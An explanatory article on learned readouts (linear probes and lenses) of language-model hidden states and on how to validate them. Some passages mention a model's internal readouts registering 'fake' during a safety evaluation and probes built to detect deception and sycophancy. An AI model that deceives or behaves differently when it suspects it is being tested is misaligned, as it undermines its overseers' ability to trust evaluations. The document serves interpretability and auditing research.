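# Learned readouts of a language model's hidden states, and how to validate them

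## Hidden states, probes and lenses

A learned readout is a small fitted map, usually linear, that turns a neural network's internal state into something a person can read. Most work on readouts concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which take in text and continue it one piece at a time. Such a model computes a long series of vectors between input and output, each a list of a few thousand unlabeled numbers. A readout takes one of these vectors and returns either a score for a chosen concept or a ranked list of words.

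People who study how models compute and people who audit models for safety both rely on readouts, because a model's internal state can hold information that its output text leaves out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that the words "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in a model's readouts during a safety evaluation. But a readout returns a score or a word list for any vector, even a random one, so its output has to be validated, which takes much longer than the afternoon needed to build the readout.

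### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) follows the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" through Gemma-3-4b, a Google model with 34 layers and freely downloadable weights. Continuing this prompt well takes two steps of recall, first that the animal that spins webs is a spider, and then that a spider has eight legs. The word "spider" never appears in the prompt, so if the model uses it as an intermediate step, the evidence must be inside the model.

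The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and many recent models have several times more. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, and every layer then updates the vector at each position. The vector at one layer and one position is a hidden state.

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions into the current one. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small nonlinear network, then transforms each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in, instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the hidden state after layer k is

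h(k) = h(k−1) + attention output(k) + MLP output(k)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes the hidden state after layer k as the starting vector plus everything that layers 1 to k have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its additive structure is a large part of why intermediate layers can be read at all, because something that layer 10 adds can still be there, in much the same form, at layer 20.

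After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by its unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get a score (a logit) for each token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities at the last position, "has", are the model's prediction for the next token. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

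### Probes and lenses

A probe is a classifier or regressor that someone trains on hidden states to predict one chosen property. In the simplest case it holds a weight vector w, as long as the hidden state, and a single number b:

score = w·h + b

The dot product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Adding b gives the score, which a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts into a probability. For example, if a hidden state has only two entries, h = (2, −1), and the probe has w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the sigmoid gives 0.82. If the property is "this text is about a spider", the probe's estimate is an 82% probability that the text has it. The values of w and b are learned from labelled examples, so someone must first choose the property and collect hidden states from texts with and without it.

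A lens needs no labels. It multiplies an intermediate hidden state by the model's own unembedding matrix, sometimes after a fitted correction for that layer, to score every token in the vocabulary. People usually look at the highest-scoring tokens. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the final unembedding without a correction. In *J-Space*, its top tokens included "been", "not" and "a" at the lower layers displayed. "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens, a newer fitted lens, had "spiders" among its top tokens at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24.

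Apart from the rescaling step, a lens amounts to a bank of linear probes, one per token, whose weight vectors come from the model instead of from labelled data. A lens can turn up a word that nobody was looking for, but it handles concepts that take several tokens to write poorly. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into fragments, so a lens that ranks "photo" first leaves it unclear whether the concept is photoperiodism or photography. A probe can target a property that no single token names, such as whether the user is a minor, but it measures only the property its builder chose.

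Probes came first. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) worked with image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it. To avoid disturbing the network, they kept the probes' training signal from reaching its weights. Their probe was the multi-class version of the formula above, softmax(Wh + b), with one row of W per class. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of validation images, compared with 77% after the eighth of sixteen blocks and 31% after the last. The error fell at almost every block.

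That fall occurs even though each layer computes its output from the layer before, and so cannot contain more information about the image than that layer did. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains all the information, but no one would quickly recognize the lion from it. A probe's score therefore reflects how easily a linear map can extract the information from a layer, and a low score does not mean that the information is missing.

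The logit lens dates from 2020, when a blogger writing as nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's unembedding matrix to the hidden states of its intermediate layers. The top-ranked tokens were often nonsense in early layers, but they tended to become sensible guesses at the next token well before the final layer.

### Why the map is usually linear

A nonlinear probe often scores higher than a linear one, but the main objection to it is that its hidden layers can compute the property from simpler information in the representation. In the extreme case, a probe that is itself a language model could recover almost any property from the tokens' starting vectors, before the first model has processed them. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that a representation encodes and one that someone can compute from it. A linear map can only weight and add its inputs, so when a linear probe succeeds,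 the network has probably done most of the computation already. Linear probes are also easy to fit. The training problem is convex, meaning that every local minimum is a global one, so an unlucky starting point does not explain a bad score.

However, how weak a linear map is depends on the amount of data. With 4,000 numbers per hidden state and 2,000 labelled examples, a linear probe can generally fit any labelling of its training set, even a random one. Alain and Bengio saw this risk of overfitting in Inception v3, another image network, where some early layers produce a few million numbers per image, so they gave each probe a fixed random subset of 1,000.

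Whether a linear readout finds a property depends on how the model stores it. The linear representation hypothesis is that models store concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. The strong form covers all concepts, and the weak form only some. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformers but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some human-readable concepts. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that whether the hypothesis holds has no general answer and can be tested only for a stated model, layer, property and set of texts.

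Their survey lists several properties that models store in other shapes. For example, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week on a circle. A linear probe partly works here, which may be worse than failing outright. If Monday is at angle zero, the other days are evenly spaced, and the probe's direction points at Monday, then Monday scores 1.00, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, and Thursday and Friday both score −0.90. A cut-off at 0.8 detects Monday perfectly, but that accuracy doesn't reveal the circle. The same direction cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, and pushing a hidden state along it does not advance the day by one. Some recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer) store a token's position in concentric shells. No flat boundary separates an inner shell from the one around it, so a linear probe does badly even though the information is all present.

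A probe can also score poorly because it targets the wrong property. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified discs as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence that the model stored the board nonlinearly. When Nanda and colleagues (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, and no linear map can compute an exclusive-or.

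A linear probe can miss a concept even when the hidden state is a sum of concept directions. If a model stores far more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions, the directions overlap, and the interference may prevent a linear map from recovering each concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that the linear representation hypothesis usually combines: that hidden states are sums of concept directions, and that a linear map can recover each concept. The paper proves that the number of concepts a model can store can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when linear recovery is required. The proof doesn't establish how trained models use this capacity.

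In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer architecture forces linear readouts to work as often as they do, despite these exceptions. Parts of a transformer take in hidden states through linear maps, notably the unembedding matrix and the part of attention that carries content from one position to another. Suppose that such a map W takes in h, and that some weighted sum of its outputs, φ·(Wh), gives the value of a concept. This sum equals w·h, where the vector w depends on W and φ but not on the text. If two texts should give the same value, say one with the word "France" and one with "the country of the Eiffel Tower", their hidden states must satisfy w·h₁ = w·h₂, so the difference between them is perpendicular to w. The concept therefore lies along the same direction in every context, which allows a linear probe to find it.

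To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and removed its linear interface by replacing the unembedding matrix with an MLP. The MLP head got about 95% of validation problems right, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got about 20%, still well above the chance level of about 1%. With other random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. A second test used the hidden state of a class name as the probe's weight vector, without any training. This sorted indirect descriptions into six animal classes with 84% accuracy in Llama 3 8B, but only 25% in GPT-2 small, where guessing would get 17%. Both figures are for the best single attention head, so they overstate the method's accuracy.

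The derivation is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on its premise. Saurez and colleagues define the features they cover as ones that a linear interface can already decode, so the theorem cannot establish that any particular concept, such as deceptive intent, is among them. They also allow that information a model uses to decide which positions attend to which may behave differently, since that step is nonlinear. The argument does cover more of the network than the earlier theory, which applies only to the final layer, as Lee and colleagues point out. Because attention has linear maps in every layer, the argument extends to the middle layers, where probes tend to do best, though nobody has a settled explanation for why they do.

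### Measures and interventions

Work on readouts often uses two measures, KL divergence and AUROC. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, q, is from another, p. It is the sum over all tokens of p times the logarithm of p/q. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and a lens gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.8·ln(1.6) + 0.2·ln(0.4) ≈ 0.19. It is zero only when the distributions match, and it is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions here gives 0.22. AUROC is the chance that a readout scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If the positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and the negatives 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing probes because it needs no cut-off, but for the same reason, a high AUROC does not show which score should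 trigger an alarm.

The other two terms name ways of changing a hidden state while the model runs. Ablation removes or neutralises one direction and lets the model continue. The usual formula subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). Steering instead adds a direction, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. With v = (1, 0) and α = 2, h becomes (5, 4). The best-known example is the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified it, the model's replies shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

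### What a high score leaves open

Even if a spider probe reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on texts it has never seen, it may have learned the task itself instead of reading out what the model learned. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, with random weights, and the probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. Comparisons such as control tasks, which give the probe random labels to learn, are meant to catch such cases.

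Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and a probe is evidence only of the first. A hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, so testing whether the model uses what a readout detects requires an intervention. *J-Space* reports that when the Anthropic team replaced the "spider" component of Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states with "ant" on a similar prompt, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

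Another test of a readout is whether it predicts what the model does. A direction can matter to one computation while the model's behaviour depends on many others. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents tools for reading a model's hidden states and had them predict how the model would behave in altered situations. These agents did no better than agents that had only the transcript.

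## Choosing what the readout should recover

Building a readout starts with choosing its target, the property it should recover. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". From the hidden states behind that answer, a researcher could try to recover the grammar of the words, whether the completed statement is true, the upcoming "8", what the model will do later in the conversation, or the spider that the prompt describes but never names. These targets need different labels, and a readout that succeeds on one may fail on the others.

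### Five targets for one prompt

The simplest target is a fact about the input, such as each word's part of speech, which people label by hand. High accuracy is easy to reach, so a probe should be judged by its margin over one that sees only the word, without its context. If "spins" is a verb in 90% of its uses and a noun otherwise, the word alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about its part of speech, and a hidden state can remove no more than that. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT, a Google language model from 2018, in eleven languages. BERT's hidden states gave more information about part of speech than a control that kept only the word's identity in just five of them.

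A lens is a poor tool for this target. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that put different questions before the same passage. When the model was asked for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top tokens. When the model was asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared among them at three positions.

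A readout can also target a fact about the world, such as whether the animal that spins webs has eight legs. Labels can come from a reference work or from a program that checks answers. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) takes its labels from Lean, which accepts or rejects mathematical proofs, and from KataGo, a Go engine that estimates each side's chance of winning.

The builder must also decide which kind of truth to track, because a statement can be false in the world but true in the situation that a text describes. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) tracks truth in the described situation. Its labels record whether a short text about a chest, a key and an apple makes each proposition about them true, false or unknown. A third option is to track what the model accepts as true, which requires testing statements on which the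 model and the world might disagree. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) put false statements in the prompt and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in a lens readout while the model wrote its answer. It found no sign that the model regarded the statements as false. This is weak evidence that the model believed them, since it could represent falsity in a form that a list of words doesn't capture.

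If the target is the model's coming output, here "8", running the model produces the labels. A readout succeeds if it can use an earlier layer's hidden state to match the model's final prediction. Researchers measure the match by KL divergence or by how often the top tokens agree. The tuned lens suits this target because it is trained to match the final prediction. But the Anthropic team found that on prompts with an unspoken step, it tended to "skip ahead" to the answer, so it is less useful for finding the spider.

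When a model is asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, "spider" is an unspoken intermediate step, and neither the prompt nor the answer labels it. Researchers therefore write prompts whose solution seems to require a known step. The model may still skip that step, since it could have memorised a direct link between webs and the number eight. Some words also rank fairly high in a lens for reasons unrelated to the step. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, corrects for this by subtracting the hit rate of a control entity. An entity scores a hit at a layer if one of its tokens is in the lens's top 100, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,256. If "spider" scored a hit at 60% of layers and an unrelated animal at 10%, the result would be 0.5. Stronger evidence comes from replacing the step inside the model and checking that the answer changes to match.

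The remaining target is the model's later behaviour, such as whether it will keep its answer of 8 when a user insists on 6. Researchers get the labels by letting the conversation continue, usually many times, because sampled replies vary. They can also label a hidden state by whether patching it into another run changes that run's answer. The readout succeeds if it predicts the behaviour in conversations unlike those in its training set.

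### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose a probe for "spider" scores well. Its builder might want to make any of four claims, each generally harder to support than the one before it.

| Claim | In the spider example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The information is decodable | The probe recognises spider prompts that it has not seen | Accuracy on held-out data, compared with a control task that has random labels |
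| It is decodable beyond what the text alone gives | The probe beats a classifier that sees only the words | Text-only baselines |
| The model uses it | Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to 6 | Ablation, steering and swaps |
| It predicts behaviour on new inputs | The readout indicates which unfamiliar animal questions the model will get wrong | Predictions checked against what the model does |

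The claim about going beyond the text cannot be literally true. Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's hidden states contain no more information about a property than the sentence does, because processing a sentence cannot add information. The claim must therefore be about how easily a limited classifier can extract the property. The theorem assumes an ideal reader who already knows that spiders spin webs. A classifier that counts words starts without that knowledge, so a probe that beats it may be using what the model has learned about animals, which is what the builder of a spider probe hopes to find.

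If every training prompt that implies a spider mentions webs, counting words is enough to identify those prompts. The Anthropic team built probes for intermediate steps by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the same step through different clues and asked different questions. A good test set would go further and use clues absent from the training set, such as the animal that frightened Miss Muffet.

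Comparing a hidden state's accuracy with a baseline's can also mislead. A hidden state may predict part of speech no better than word identity does, yet contain information about it from context that word identity lacks. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures how much adding the hidden state improves a probe that already has the baseline. By this measure, part of speech was accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

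Text-only baselines have changed the conclusions of several studies. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes on hidden states to predict whether a model would intervene or abstain. The probes beat a word-count classifier only modestly before the model had reasoned in writing, but by a wide margin afterwards. The early scores were therefore poor evidence that the model had already decided.

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) had a language model choose among paths in small worlds described in text, and trained a probe to identify a path that the model had not chosen. The probe's accuracy on 293 matched pairs was 2%, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that had only the text and the model's choice. A follow-up showed that a probe able to identify the chosen path can sometimes find the unchosen one by elimination. In a redesigned experiment, accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sion does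 not conclude that the model ignored the other paths, because a failed probe is evidence only about that probe and the cases it was tested on.

Information can also be easy to decode but have no effect on the task. The Anthropic team gave Claude eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. When the team replaced it with "French" and asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still continued in Spanish. An intervention that changes the answer on one task is not evidence that the model uses the same information on another.

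How strongly readable information influences the output also depends on its position and on the model. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that take in images and text, researchers could read an intermediate result (a state or country) both at a city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city's name redirected the answer more often. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear maps could recover relations such as a concept's parent category in all four models tested, but the same directions had only a weak influence on the words Qwen3 14B predicted.

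Changing a model's output by intervening on a component does not show that the model used the probe's direction to reach its original output. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) makes this distinction for models that grade other models' answers. It matters in practice because *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds that many of the features a probe relies on do little to drive behaviour.

Most users of a readout care about the claim about behaviour, but that claim does not strictly include the claim about use. A probe for a prompt's topic might predict refusals well even if the model bases refusals on something else that correlates with the topic. Decodability also does not guarantee that the model's text will agree with the readout. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained models so that the hidden states behind a written explanation would predict a verifier's label. On a task about computer code,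 the labels were decodable 98.6% of the time, yet the explanations were fluent descriptions of unrelated algorithms.

### Does an intermediate state have a true meaning?

A lens returns words for a hidden state that nobody has labelled, so its builder can't check the output against labels the way a probe's builder can. When two lenses disagree, it is unclear what would make either of them right.

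One view is that meaning is defined only at the final layer. There, the unembedding matrix assigns each token a region of the space, and a hidden state means the token whose region it falls in. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, point out that earlier layers have no such ground truth, so researchers can compare lenses only indirectly, through other tasks. Their solution is to derive the earlier meanings from the final one. They take a hidden state h at some layer, run it through the remaining layers while its position attends only to itself, and record the top token:

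label(h) = the token j with the highest score Gⱼ(h)

Here G is the rest of the network without attention to other positions. The best argument for this definition is that it depends only on the model. It needs no corpus, training or second model, and everyone who applies it to the same state gets the same label.

The main objection to this definition is that it removes attention's transfer of information between words, which the model normally relies on. If the model works out "spider" at the word "webs", attention has to carry that result to the last word of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. A single label is also an incomplete description of a state that may hold both "spider" and "legs". Ma and Wolfinger show that in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, their readout stays on the correct token after reaching it, while the logit lens keeps fluctuating until the last layers. But a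 stable readout can still be wrong about the intermediate layers.

The other view defines a hidden state's meaning by its causal effect, so a state means "spider" to the extent that it makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later. The Jacobian lens estimates this by averaging the effects of small changes to the hidden state over a thousand prompts. The best argument for the causal view is that it makes testable predictions, such as that the answer will change from 8 to 6 when "ant" replaces "spider". The Anthropic team tried such swaps on 50 two-step prompts, and the predicted answer ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Because the "spider" direction might have contained some "8", the team also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a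 median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used the intermediate step before it had the answer.

But an average over a thousand other prompts may not describe the prompt being read. "Spanish" had the same place in the lens whether or not the task depended on it. Swaps of number words mostly failed, and the team could not tell whether the model handles small numbers in another way or the lens had the wrong directions for them.

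The two views are similar in that both use an effect on the output as the label. Ma and Wolfinger measure this effect with all other words removed, while Anthropic averages it over many contexts, so neither label gives the effect in a particular prompt. To find out whether the model used "spider" as an intermediate step on a given prompt, a researcher has to intervene on that prompt, whichever lens suggested the word. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, also treats the Jacobian lens as a useful but limited tool, for example for generating hypotheses in audits.

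### Aligned probing

A study can also include the model's behaviour in its design from the start. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) did this for toxic language in more than 20 models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families. They gave each model prompts of varying toxicity, sampled 25 continuations per prompt, and scored all the texts with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. They measured the model's behaviour on each prompt by the highest toxicity score among its 25 continuations.

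From the same runs, they averaged the hidden states at each layer, separately for the prompt and the continuation. Linear probes then predicted toxicity scores from these averages, in four combinations:

| | Toxicity of the prompt | Toxicity of the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states from the prompt | Input | Backward |
| Hidden states from the continuation | Forward | Output |

Encoding strength is the correlation between predicted and actual scores. Each model has both an encoding strength and a behaviour score, so Waldis and colleagues could correlate the two across models.

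The models encoded toxicity strongly, especially in the lower layers, whereas earlier work had located it in the upper ones. Models that encoded more about a prompt's toxicity tended to produce less toxic text, possibly because a model has to recognise toxic input to avoid continuing in the same style. Waldis and colleagues also report causal evidence for this link. But less toxic output does not always come with stronger encoding, because detoxifying a model with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, substantially reduced the encoding. Rephrasing the prompts or storing the weights at lower precision had little effect on it.

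The Backward probe comes closest to recovering later behaviour, since it uses hidden states computed before the model writes anything to predict what it will write. But toxic prompts tend to draw toxic continuations, so the probe could score well just by detecting a toxic prompt, and only a text-only baseline can rule that out. The correlation across models also rests on some 20 cases from three families, which are not independent. Toxicity is convenient to study this way because a classifier can score it from the text. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) notes that readouts should offer more of an advantage for behaviours such as deception, where checking the output fails. Reliable behaviour labels for deception are much harder to get for the same reason.

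## Training a linear probe on labelled examples

Once builders have a target and a source of labels, they usually write matched examples, run the frozen model on them, and pick a token position and a layer. They then standardise the hidden states, fit the probe's weights, choose the penalty strength on held-out data, and test the result once. Fitting the weights is the easy part, and most mistakes that produce misleading scores happen before it.

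In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason in writing about questions from 25 tasks. They then patched each hidden state from the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the hidden state "recovering" if the patched run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise, and trained probes to predict this label from the hidden state alone.

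### Writing matched examples

A probe can use anything that separates the classes in its training data, including topic and wording, so builders try to write pairs of examples that differ only in the target property.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built pairs of deception prompts from 306 true facts. In each pair, one prompt began with an instruction that the assistant was honest and the other with an instruction that it was deceptive. Both continued with the same unfinished statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe read only the statement, because the instruction contained the label. The wording it read was therefore identical within each pair, but the probe may learn to detect that the model was told to deceive rather than that it intends to.

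Their sycophancy pairs needed a different safeguard. In one pair, a professor asserts that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either agrees or says it is in Kyrgyzstan. A probe could classify such pairs correctly just by detecting agreement, so in 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the reply agrees with a professor who is right.

Builders can also make negative examples by editing existing text. For *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences and made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few words. A language model judged about 94% of a sample of the edited sentences to be ungrammatical. However, the probe might learn to detect the editing, since people rarely make mistakes of this kind. Wang and colleagues therefore tested it on collections of sentences compiled by linguists, where it separated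 grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the probed model's own probabilities did.

Some concepts can't be removed from a passage by rewriting it. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) creates negative examples for hedging this way, but has to take those for academic tone from other sources. Every concept in the benchmark draws on at least three source domains, so that a probe cannot succeed by learning the vocabulary of one.

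### Running the model and splitting the data

The model's weights stay fixed, so the builder can run each text through the model once and store the hidden states. Trying many probes afterwards then takes little compute. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) stored one hidden state per layer for 600 prompts, in a model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per hidden state. That is about 55 million numbers, or 220 megabytes at four bytes each.

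Small errors in preparing the text can ruin a probe. Chat templates usually add a start-of-text marker, and tokenising the result can add a second one. With the duplicate, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.534, about chance, and removing it changed both the score and the choice of layer. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a limit of 384 tokens made the two texts in each of 615 pairs identical, because they differed only after the cut.

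The builder sets test data aside before comparing any options. Hidden states from one text share its topic and wording, and often its label, so if some are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the text. Mehrafarin and Konstas had 1.77 million hidden states per layer from Llama, but these came from only 9,120 questions. They divided the questions into five folds, kept all hidden states from a question in the same fold, and scored each fold with a probe trained on the other four.

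Related examples should stay on the same side of the train-test split, whether they share a question, a conversation or a person. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used questions about scientists to test ways of detecting a model's wrong answers. On Llama, one small neural network had an AUROC of 0.765 when all questions about a scientist stayed on the same side of the split, and 0.904 when the split was random. Another method gained only 0.009 from the random split, so how much a random split inflates the score depends on the probe.

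Leakage can also push a score below chance. If a split separates the two members of a matched pair, the test example closely resembles a training example with the opposite label. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports 24% accuracy with such a split and 56% when pairs stayed together. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, the same mistake led to scores of 21.75% for one probe and 84.5% for another. The 84.5% score was inflated because the dataset contained each pair's difference vector and its exact negation, so a probe that had fitted one automatically got the other right. The paper recommends counting the units that appear on both sides of a split and requiring that count to be zero.

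Duplicates are harder to notice. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compared two models trained on random data, so there was no honesty-related difference to find. The probe still had an AUROC near 1.0 because identical hidden states were on both sides of the split. Grouping does not always change the result, but the only way to find out is to run the grouped version. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), scores with and without grouping agreed to within 0.003 for all five models.

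Error bars should also account for answers that share a question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) computes its confidence intervals by resampling questions instead of answers. If there were 100 answers to each of 50 questions, and answers to the same question always got the same result, resampling answers would make the interval ten times too narrow.

### Which tokens and which layer to read

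A text of 200 tokens has 200 hidden states at each layer, but the label usually applies to the whole text. The simplest solution is to use only the last token's hidden state, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only the last position has access to the whole text. Wang and colleagues did this for grammaticality, which a reader often cannot judge until the sentence ends.

The main alternative is to score every token and take the mean:

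score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ + b

Averaging over tokens suits properties that run through a text, such as its tone. If only one token in a hundred carries the signal, however, averaging divides the signal by a hundred. Taking the maximum preserves a signal at a single token but is more sensitive to outliers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found the last token best for detecting environmental content in company-related text, and the maximum best for social and governance content.

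A probe can also learn which tokens to read. EleutherAI, an open research group, calls such a probe an attention probe. It has a query vector q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and a value vector v, which does the work of an ordinary probe:

aⱼ = softmax over all tokens of (q·hⱼ + c·j)

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ)

The learned number c lets the probe give more weight to early or late positions. If three tokens have attention scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If their values are 3, 0 and −1, the probe's score is 2.25, compared with 0.67 for a plain mean. An attention probe can have several heads, each with its own q, c and v, and it adds up their outputs.

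EleutherAI tested this design on two small Gemma models. On one group of datasets, which included news topics, jailbreak attempts and short biographies, mean probes generally beat last-token probes, and attention probes with eight heads mostly beat both. Results with a single head were mixed. On the other group, called Neurons in a Haystack, last-token probes beat mean probes, and attention probes were not clearly better than last-token ones. This is surprising, because an attention probe with a large enough c is a last-token probe, so it should be able to do at least as well. The extra parameters probably make it harder to train. EleutherAI also used different optimisers for the two kinds of probe, and the optimiser alone made a noticeable difference to mean probes. On present evidence, attention pooling is more useful for avoiding the choice between the mean and the last token than for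 beating the better of them.

The gaps between pooling rules are often small. Agarwal compared 19 rules on 17 concepts in three models. The best, which pools over windows of the text, had a mean AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The gap was larger, 0.04 to 0.11, on concepts where scores were neither near perfect nor near chance. Changing the method of turning examples into a direction had a much larger average effect, about 0.15. Leaving out tokens that cannot matter also helps. In the data that Bajwa and Poesio used for high-stakes situations, 53% of the tokens belonged to the chat template and were the same in both classes.

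Builders usually choose a layer by training a separate probe at each candidate layer and comparing the probes on validation data. Choosing the layer with the best test score inflates the reported result. If 32 layers were equally good and each test score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score would overstate that layer's accuracy by about 4 points on average. Errors are correlated across real layers, which makes the inflation smaller but does not remove it. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) reports the best test layer only as an "oracle" figure and does not treat it as a valid way to select a layer.

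The data used to pick a probe's layer can change a study's conclusion. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical text in textbook style and tested them on other styles. When the researchers picked the best layer for each style on the evaluation data, the probes lost an average of 0.095 AUROC outside textbook style. When they picked the layer on textbook data alone, the average loss was 0.160, which is closer to what a user without data in the new style should expect.

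### Standardising, fitting and choosing the penalty

Some entries of a hidden state vary far more than others, so builders usually standardise each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the penalty on large weights leads the probe to make little use of entries that vary little, even if they are informative. For example, an entry with a standard deviation of 0.1 needs a weight 100 times as large as an entry with a standard deviation of 10 to have the same influence on the score, and a penalty on squared weights is then 10,000 times as large for that entry. The builder computes the means and standard deviations on the training set only and saves them with the probe, because its weights only work on entries standardised with the same values.

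Logistic regression, the most common method, then minimises

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (α/2)‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 or 0, pᵢ is the probe's probability for example i, and α sets the strength of the L2 penalty. A positive example costs 0.11 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. When a direction separates the training classes perfectly, which is common in thousands of dimensions, making w longer always reduces the first term, so without a penalty the weights would grow forever.

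Mehrafarin and Konstas tried eight values of α, from 0.0001 to 1,000. They split the data into five folds and held out each in turn. For each value of α, they trained on three of the remaining four folds and measured AUROC on the fourth, rotating until each of the four had served once. They then refitted the probe on all four folds with the best α and scored it on the held-out fold. This nested procedure takes 165 fits per task and layer, but it scores each probe only on data that wasn't used to choose its α.

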